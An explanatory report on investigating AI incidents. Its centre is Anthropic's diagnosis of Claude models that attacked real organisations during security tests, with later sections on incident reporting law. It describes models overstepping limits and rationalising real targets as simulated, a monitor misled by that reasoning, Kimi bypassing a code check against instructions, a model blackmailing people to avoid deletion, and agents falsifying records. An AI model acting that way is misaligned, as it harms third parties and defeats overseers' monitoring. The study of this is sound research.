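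The engineers could also write each remedy as a rule and test it. The new MCAS software will stay off every time they give it readings of 74.5 and 15 degrees. The developer of a learned system may have no such rule to correct. Retraining a model to handle one bad input can change how it handles others, and an AI agent may respond differently to the same input on two runs. An investigator then has to estimate how often the harmful behaviour occurs, whereas Boeing's engineers could tell from the rules what MCAS would do.

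Adding a second check is also less reliable with AI models. Two models with similar training may well make the same mistake, whereas two sensors on opposite sides of a plane seldom fail together unless a flock of birds hits both. Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. The Spanish plants had a similar problem because many of them followed the same rule and withdrew their support at the same time.

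People can also explain their own actions, which current models can't be relied on to do. The board operator at Texas City told investigators that he had expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. His account helped explain why a falling reading hadn't worried him, and investigators could compare it with the records of earlier start-ups. An AI agent can give an equally plausible reason, but an investigator would have to check it by resampling.

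## When AI agents misbehave in a misconfigured test

In July 2026, Anthropic published a diagnosis of why several of its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. In September, after rerunning the models from points in the recorded incidents, Anthropic withdrew an important part of the diagnosis.

In each incident, a Claude model working on a simulated hacking exercise reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the exercise. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses these challenges to measure what it can do, so it runs them without the safeguards that normally block such work.

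An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have internet access, and neither noticed for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

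### From operational failure to biased reasoning

On July 30 Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models, the research model, stopped, while the oldest, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real.

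The same post contained evidence against this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic said that the model's conduct fell short of ideal regardless of what it believed, but treated its repeated statements that it was in a simulation as a reliable report of its beliefs.

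An interim post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), came out on August 31 and blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The full reversal came on September 9, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described two faults in the models:

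- Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on.
- Recklessness is continuing to pursue a task even when this could lead to harm.

Anthropic's September account is easier to believe because the company had moved away from the explanation that suited it best. By then it had also agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that took part in the OpenAI inquiry, examine the same transcripts.

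### The connection, the prompts and the model

At least three factors contributed to the incidents: the open connection, the prompts and the models' own tendencies.

The open internet connection was part of the environment, meaning the test setup. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if Irregular's environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is very probably right, since the Claude models used a path that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolation. But like the engineer's role in the Kiro outage, the connection only made the harm possible. It doesn't explain why a model that came across a real company's systems went on to attack them.

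A later incident involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Isolating tests protects the public during testing but does not change the model's tendencies, and most agents in use also have internet access.

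The prompts had a specification gap because they didn't state which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. They also contained a false statement. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This is good advice because a false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to treat a real website as fake, while an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

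Some of the tasks had also become impossible. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped it. It tried seven more times before the run ended. When researchers reran the research model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This is strong evidence that having no way to end the task contributed to the research model's attack.

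An investigator can isolate the model's own contribution by giving different models the same transcript. Anthropic gave nine models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. So the setup did not force the outcome, and a model with different training would probably have behaved better at that point. But at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. A model's tendency to behave badly depends on the situation, so investigators shouldn't expect a single ranking of models from safe to dangerous.

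As with the wet warehouse floor and the old specification, there is no single way to divide the harm among these factors. Anthropic wrote the prompts, trained the models and shared responsibility with Irregular for the connection, so most of the blame stays with Anthropic whichever factor it emphasises.

### Resampling the incidents

Researchers can run the but-for test as an experiment by resampling. Anthropic's researchers chose a decision point, such as the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, 67 actions into a run of almost 1,900. They changed something the model had just read, then ran the model from that point many times. To follow it for several turns, they had another Claude model simulate the replies from outside computers. An AI grader then classified what the model did, so the researchers could compare its behavior with and without the edit.

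First, they needed to know whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. They showed each piece of output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs likely to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places, about 1 percent of its actions. For 72 percent, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

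The gap between 79 and 1 percent probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access, and anyone who trusted that statement would have some reason to discount a realistic-looking website. The researchers also asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the run. Showing the copies the prompt along with each output would help separate the effect of the false statement from that of the model's own earlier reasoning. Still, the false statement can hardly justify dismissing so many clues over so many hours.

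The edits gave these results for Mythos 5:

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Clues that the environment was simulated | No clear change in its actions |
| Clues that the environment was real | No clear change in its actions |
| A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Dropped the original action in every rerun; in 22 percent, looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
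| A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before its next turn | Stopped in 90 percent of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 percent of reruns |

At the point of commitment, clues that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the test's boundaries in about 45 percent of reruns, whether or not the clues were present. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

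This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, weakening the belief should have reduced the attacks. The outright statement did stop the original action, so whether the system was real had some effect on the model's behavior, but only when the text was unambiguous. Another possible reading is that the model treated the odd line as a hint from the people running the test, since a real computer doesn't normally announce that it isn't part of a simulation.

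The scope reminder results cast some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. The reminder lost much of its force within three turns, and these runs went on for at least ten hours. However, the researchers added it when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan. A limit in place from the start might prevent the plan from forming, but these experiments didn't test that.

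Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the test network and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, and the model kept engaging with its systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, nearly all of it limited to reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission, so an explicit list of permitted targets would have addressed the problem.

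Resampling also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account, in which the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. The model might have stopped later in the other reruns if it had a fresh chance of stopping at every step, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it would have.

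### Asking the model about its actions

Researchers can also pause a transcript and question the model, as if somebody had interrupted the test. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that the plan might affect the real world. This fell to around 15 percent within about 200 actions and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. The decline occurred even though most of the new evidence suggested that the target was real.

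The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7 percent of the time. An investigator who asked only one question would have got an answer that depended heavily on when the question was asked and how it was worded.

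Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output showed some signs that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts when it called its environment simulated. But the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

### AISI's experiments

AISI investigated its own incident, in discussion with Anthropic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that a model receives during a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every rerun they observed, even with all 16. When they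 also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 reruns.

This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped the original action. The incidents were different, but the position of the information may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the latest text the model read, while AISI put its edits in a long summary that also contained the old plan and some contradictory remarks. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that people normally state a test's scope in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't show how often the model would disobey a prompt.

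Their study of the model's reasoning is stronger evidence of bias. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the target, such as inferring that a programmer must be an AI because their files included instructions for an AI assistant. All the invalid arguments they identified concluded that the target was simulated, whereas honest confusion should also produce some bad arguments that it was real.

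Mythos 5 wasn't the only model whose actions didn't match its answers. Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended somewhat on the question. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, but perhaps partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment.

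### Replicating the whole test

Resampling starts in the middle of an incident, so some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing what is already in the record. *Why did my model do that*, an earlier set of case studies, describes a similar effect in DeepSeek R1, which deceived in one setting to stay consistent with previous behaviour that the researchers had written for it. To avoid this problem, Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which models started from scratch.

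One test was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Both improved on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in only 21 and 22 percent of runs. The results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and they don't show a steady decline in harmful actions from one generation to the next.

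Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Another of its tests gives some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Such impossible tasks may be rare in practice, but broken tools and missing permissions are fairly common.

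### Simulated replies and AI graders

The rates from these replications are less certain than the differences between models. An AI auditor ran each simulated exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. The simulation may also have contained clues that it wasn't real. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

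A model that does damage only when it correctly recognises a simulation might behave well elsewhere, but in the original incidents, models called the real internet a simulation and attacked it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right as long as nobody uses the rate of bad behaviour in the test to predict the rate in real use.

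Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify what models wrote and did, and its staff could not check every result by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single percentage, but it should skew the results for the edited and unedited versions of a transcript by similar amounts. Anthropic is therefore most confident in comparisons such as those in the resampling experiments.

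Biased reasoning can mislead an AI that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's statements about a simulation persuaded it that the activity was permitted. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic's own staff had made much the same mistake in July. An investigator can guard against this mistake by having one person or grader judge the actions without seeing the agent's explanations.

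### Where the tendency came from

Anthropic looked for a cause in the models' training, which OpenAI's agreement with outside investigators had excluded. It found no single root cause, but it found a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

Anthropic prepared training exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and there were weak signs that the exercises made a model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

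In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That supports Anthropic's explanation, though an AI grader assigned both scores, based on only 12 scenarios.

Mythos 5 had also trained on imitation websites and applications. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by writing, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Faults in the training environment had made some of those tasks impossible to solve. Anthropic suggests that practice in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. However, the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it.

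Given these findings, the model's disposition was partly due to a specification gap in its training. Mythos 5 had too little practice in stopping, and people at Anthropic had weighed that practice against convenience. The next step in a systems-theoretic analysis would be to examine why the alignment tests showed them so little difference between the two versions.

### Mistakes and misalignment in the narrower sense

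Anthropic uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that departs from what people intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses it only for bad actions that a system took knowing they violated the user's intent. If the system caused harm without realising it, the paper calls that a mistake. The difference affects the remedy. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately working against its user will look for a way around the filter.

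The post uses the term "model forensics" for telling them apart. One of its ten examples of alarming behaviour with a more innocent explanation comes from Hopman and colleagues, who studied a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent.

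The one-sentence instruction greatly increased the blackmail, so quoting only the 86 percent figure would give a misleading picture of the model. But 18 percent is still a high rate of blackmail, and the experiment does not explain it.

The paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination* (titled *Model Forensics* in another version), provides six practice settings in which models misbehave. Its method is to form hypotheses about why a model acted and test their predictions. In one case from the post, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to save a small change to some software. An automatic check blocked the change because the software already contained many errors. In 13 percent of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the check instead of correcting the errors.

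The researchers first asked whether the model was taking the shortcut deliberately to avoid work, and two results suggested that it was. The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to correct, as expected if it was avoiding work. And when asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

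Showing misalignment in the narrower sense also requires showing that the model knew the user would object. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, so they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They accept that they could be wrong, since the model might have recognised the test, failed to understand the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

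These tests give mixed results for the Claude incidents. Opus 4.7's behaviour looks closest to a reckless mistake, because the model generally answered that it had permission and stopped when given a note that it did not. The findings on Mythos 5 are more troubling. Copies of the model recognised most of the evidence as real, and in AISI's experiments it attacked in situations where it answered that attacking would harm people. But Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence of its actions, and the model pursued only the exercise it had been given.

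Biased reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that keeps explaining away the evidence may never have the knowledge that the narrower definition requires, but calling the result an innocent mistake seems too generous. Courts have a similar difficulty with people who deliberately avoid finding out what they are carrying across a border. A report can avoid the difficulty by stating what the model wrote, what it did, and how both changed when somebody edited the evidence, without claiming to know what the model believed.

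People can also accept an innocent explanation too readily. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* argues that people very often object that a model was merely confused, and that this objection was wrong about OpenAI's o3. Anthropic's July account shows how natural the objection can be for a developer that has three incidents to explain in a week.

### METR's independent investigation

By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on the Claude incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on September 9, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement covers all four incidents, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

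In the meantime, METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for the investigation. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on the company's own report. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

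For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. If Anthropic can also redact the incident report, the findings about how it trained Mythos 5 are the most likely to be published incomplete. Outsiders can already check some of the analysis of the model's behaviour, because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript.

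## Writing the finding and recording the cause

Most people will read only the one or two sentences that state the cause of an incident, not the Mythos 5 transcript or the hundreds of pages that investigators write about a crash. Journalists, lawyers and database editors will copy those sentences, so a careful investigation can lose most of its value if the cause is recorded only as "human error".

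### What a finding should contain

A useful finding names the trigger, the gap or fault it activated and the controls that should have caught the problem, with the evidence and a level of confidence for each. For the hospital shuttle that braked hard for a cloud of steam, it could look like this:

| Part | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Steam from a heating vent crossed the road, and the software classified it as a solid obstacle | Shuttle's log and recording | High |
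| Specification gap | The manufacturer did not require the shuttle to slow gradually for a distant object it could not identify | Requirements documents | High |
| Control: testing | The manufacturer's test gave the old and new software the same score, though only the new version braked hard for steam | Replays through both versions | High that they differ; low on why |
| Control: monitoring | The manufacturer tracked unnecessary stops only as a fleet average and did not look into 11 hard stops at the vent | Shuttle's log; fleet reports | High that nobody looked; moderate that looking would have prevented the injury |

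The last row has two levels of confidence because it contains two claims. It is usually easier to show that a factor was present, such as the warehouse worker's missing vest, than to show that it made a difference. A single level of confidence would hide which part of a finding is weak.

The choice of verb matters too. Amazon's misconfigured role allowed a deletion but didn't prompt it, so "caused" is too strong. "Failed to" implies a duty, and the finding should state where that duty came from. For an AI model, "wrote" is safer than "believed", as Anthropic learned from its July diagnosis. A finding should also list what the investigators could not examine, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did.

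### Three sentences to rewrite

By calling the incident "user error, not AI", Amazon blamed one necessary factor and dismissed another. If the Financial Times' sources are right, a better version would be: "Kiro deleted a live environment, and an engineer's over-broad role allowed the command. AWS did not require a second person to approve it. The reason Kiro chose deletion is unknown." Amazon's wording would be reasonable if the log showed that the engineer had ordered this particular deletion, or if tests showed that careful engineers with the same task and permissions usually chose deletion too.

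A finding on Cruise's crash in San Francisco could read: "A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. The software did not account for a possible collision between the other car and the pedestrian. After the impact, nothing required the robotaxi to locate her before it moved again." This is better than "an unforeseeable edge case". Cruise's chief executive called the crash an edge case, but to defend "unforeseeable", the company would need hazard lists and near-miss records from before the crash that contain nothing similar, even in general terms. It would also need to show that its software responded safely to unexpected events of any kind. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian, which is strong evidence that it did not.

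"The model went rogue" suggests that a model knowingly turned against the people it worked for. For Mythos 5, an investigator could write: "While pursuing an assigned exercise, the model attacked real systems that a misconfigured network let it reach. Its prompt falsely stated that it had no internet access. In reruns, clues that the target was real did not reduce its out-of-bounds actions." To say that the model went rogue, the investigator would need evidence that it knew people would object and carried on anyway, even without the false statement in its prompt. Attempts to hide its actions, or a goal that nobody had given it, would strengthen the case. Anthropic found neither, though the UK AI Security Institute's experiments give the claim some support.

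### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each recommendation should name the factor it addresses, the person who must act and the change it should produce. At the hospital, redirecting the vent removes the trigger at one place. Requiring gradual braking for distant, unidentified objects addresses the specification gap on every shuttle, and reviewing hard stops by location fixes the monitoring. A recommendation that matches no factor in the finding may still be a sensible precaution, but the report should label it as one, because readers tend to infer the cause from the remedy.

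To test the repair, the manufacturer's engineers could first replay the January recording through the faulty software to confirm that it still brakes hard. If it doesn't, the replay has lost something important, and a pass by the repaired software would be weak evidence that the repair works. They would then replay the same recording through the repaired software.

Then they change the conditions, trying steam from a different vent, exhaust smoke, blowing snow and a plastic bag. If the manufacturer has only taught the software to recognise steam from the original vent, the repair will pass the second step and fail this one. The engineers also need a recording with a person standing in the steam, because a shuttle that ignores steam altogether is more dangerous than one that brakes too hard for it.

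An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so one rerun without a failure is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose an agent still deletes live data in 5 percent of runs after a repair. The chance of seeing no deletion in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes about 60 runs, or about 300 if the agent deletes data in only 1 percent of runs. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so the tester should also vary the wording of the task, the tools and the permissions.

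Outsiders can seldom investigate an AI incident fully without the developer's help. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Ezell and colleagues point out that judging the patch would require the change logs for both Copilot's defences and the patch. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator also needs the exact model version and its settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. A developer should therefore keep the faulty version after replacing it.

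### When to reopen a finding

An investigator should reopen a finding when new evidence contradicts one of its parts, when missing records turn up, or when similar harm happens after the repair. A near miss can also be reason enough. If the repaired shuttle brakes hard for smoke while nobody is standing, no one is hurt, but the original finding probably described the gap too narrowly.

It helps to write down in advance what would change the conclusion. Anthropic's July diagnosis assumed that the models' statements about being in a simulation were reliable. If the post had named that as an assumption to test, readers would have known the diagnosis was provisional, and the reruns that overturned it might have come sooner.

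Investigators can reopen one part of a report without undoing the rest. Finding a dead bird near the Addis Ababa runway would change the trigger given in Ethiopia's report on flight 302, but not the finding about the single sensor. The old version should stay available with its date, so that people who relied on it can see what changed.

### What the EU's rules ask about cause

Reporting laws require companies to write about causes long before an investigation is complete. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and credit scoring, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to harm such as death, serious property damage or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

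The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so the provider can't wait for proof. The deadline is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

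The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the but-for test, under which an incident is a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes also count, so if an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the doctor's mistake doesn't release the provider from reporting.

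But the draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, which gives a provider a reason to decide early that the user was at fault. Doctors predictably trust a system that is usually right, so errors caused by that trust should not count as "unexpected". A regulator could ask for the list of foreseeable misuse that the provider made before release and compare it with what the user did.

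Article 73 also protects evidence. Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the draft, software updates, configuration changes, edited logs and disabled monitoring tools can count as alterations. OpenAI's rebuild in early July, which erased its agents' messages, shows why such a rule is useful, though Article 73 probably wouldn't have applied to those agents.

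Article 73 has little practical effect for now. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and doesn't appear to have published a final version. The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73, which is in a different chapter, seems to have kept the August 2026 date, but it will cover few systems until the high-risk rules take effect. Article 73 still doesn't cover cars and aircraft, because they have their own safety laws.

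Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. Staged reports suit causal questions because the first can give a suspected cause and the last can correct it. A draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers called for a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues note that the EU had not described how to conduct one.

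Lawyers and commentators still disagree about which events count as serious incidents that must be reported. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the rules. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal threshold, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The code of practice makes it easier to report in doubtful cases by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

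### California and the OECD

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of incident it covers:

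- access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer therefore has to decide what a model did and what the test was for before it knows whether it must report. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of their hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, but would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026)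 used this incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It is not binding, but it covers cause in more detail than the EU's template, which according to Sidhu and colleagues begins with "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Under the OECD's framework, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. These categories make reports easier to compare, but a reporter who fills them in during the first week may be guessing.

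### How a single cause distorts the statistics

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents in which AI agents deleted something important. A user's mistake was the only known factor in 20, the agent's choice was the only known factor in 10, and both were necessary in the other 70. If the form allows only one cause, an editor who prefers the human cause will attribute 90 percent of the incidents to user error, while one who prefers the technical cause will attribute 80 percent to agent behaviour. If the second editor replaces the first in January, user error will seem to fall from 90 to 20 percent within a year, even though users are making the same mistakes as before.

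A form that accepts several causes would show user mistakes in 90 incidents and agent behaviour in 80. Some incidents would be counted under both, as with the wet warehouse floor, but the figures would correctly show that addressing either factor could have prevented most of the deletions.

An automated summary can simplify the cause of an incident. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, which draws on news reports, says that Kiro's "malfunction" directly caused the harm. The entry mentions that Amazon blamed user error, but not that both explanations could be true. It calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the dispute is about a role with overly broad permissions. It also treats the outage as a disruption of critical infrastructure, when the service that failed was a tool for tracking cloud spending.

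The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes the harm to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". That phrase merges the trigger with the models' behaviour and leaves out the biased reasoning that Anthropic described in September. The entry also combines three incidents and omits the fourth, so the number of entries would differ from the number of incidents.

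The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, and these passages were meant to explain why each event counted as an incident, not to analyse its cause. Still, a researcher who searched the monitor for "malfunction" would group both events together.

More careful coding can also omit the trigger. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same automated vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse coding scheme could record both as collisions with physical injuries caused by unfamiliar conditions, even though they would need different repairs.

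Sidhu and colleagues propose a better form. Reporters first describe what the system did, without causal explanations, then record suspected contributing factors in a separate field. They can tick several, including model issues, deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context and external factors, or tick "unknown". They can revise their answers in linked follow-up reports. Reporters mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, but the form has no such option for each cause. It also has no structured way to record that one factor activated another, so an investigator would have to explain the connection between steam and a missing braking requirement in free text.

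It is unclear how often two people would code the same AI incident the same way, and Sidhu and colleagues report no measurement of this. The public AI Incident Database, which they cite, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. The workshops on the Tempe crash suggest that agreement would be only moderate, even with training and a prepared list of factors. With little effort, database editors could have two people code a sample of incidents separately and publish how often they agree on each field. They could also record who made each attribution and when, so that the Kiro entry would list "user error" as Amazon's explanation and the agent's decision as the newspaper's.
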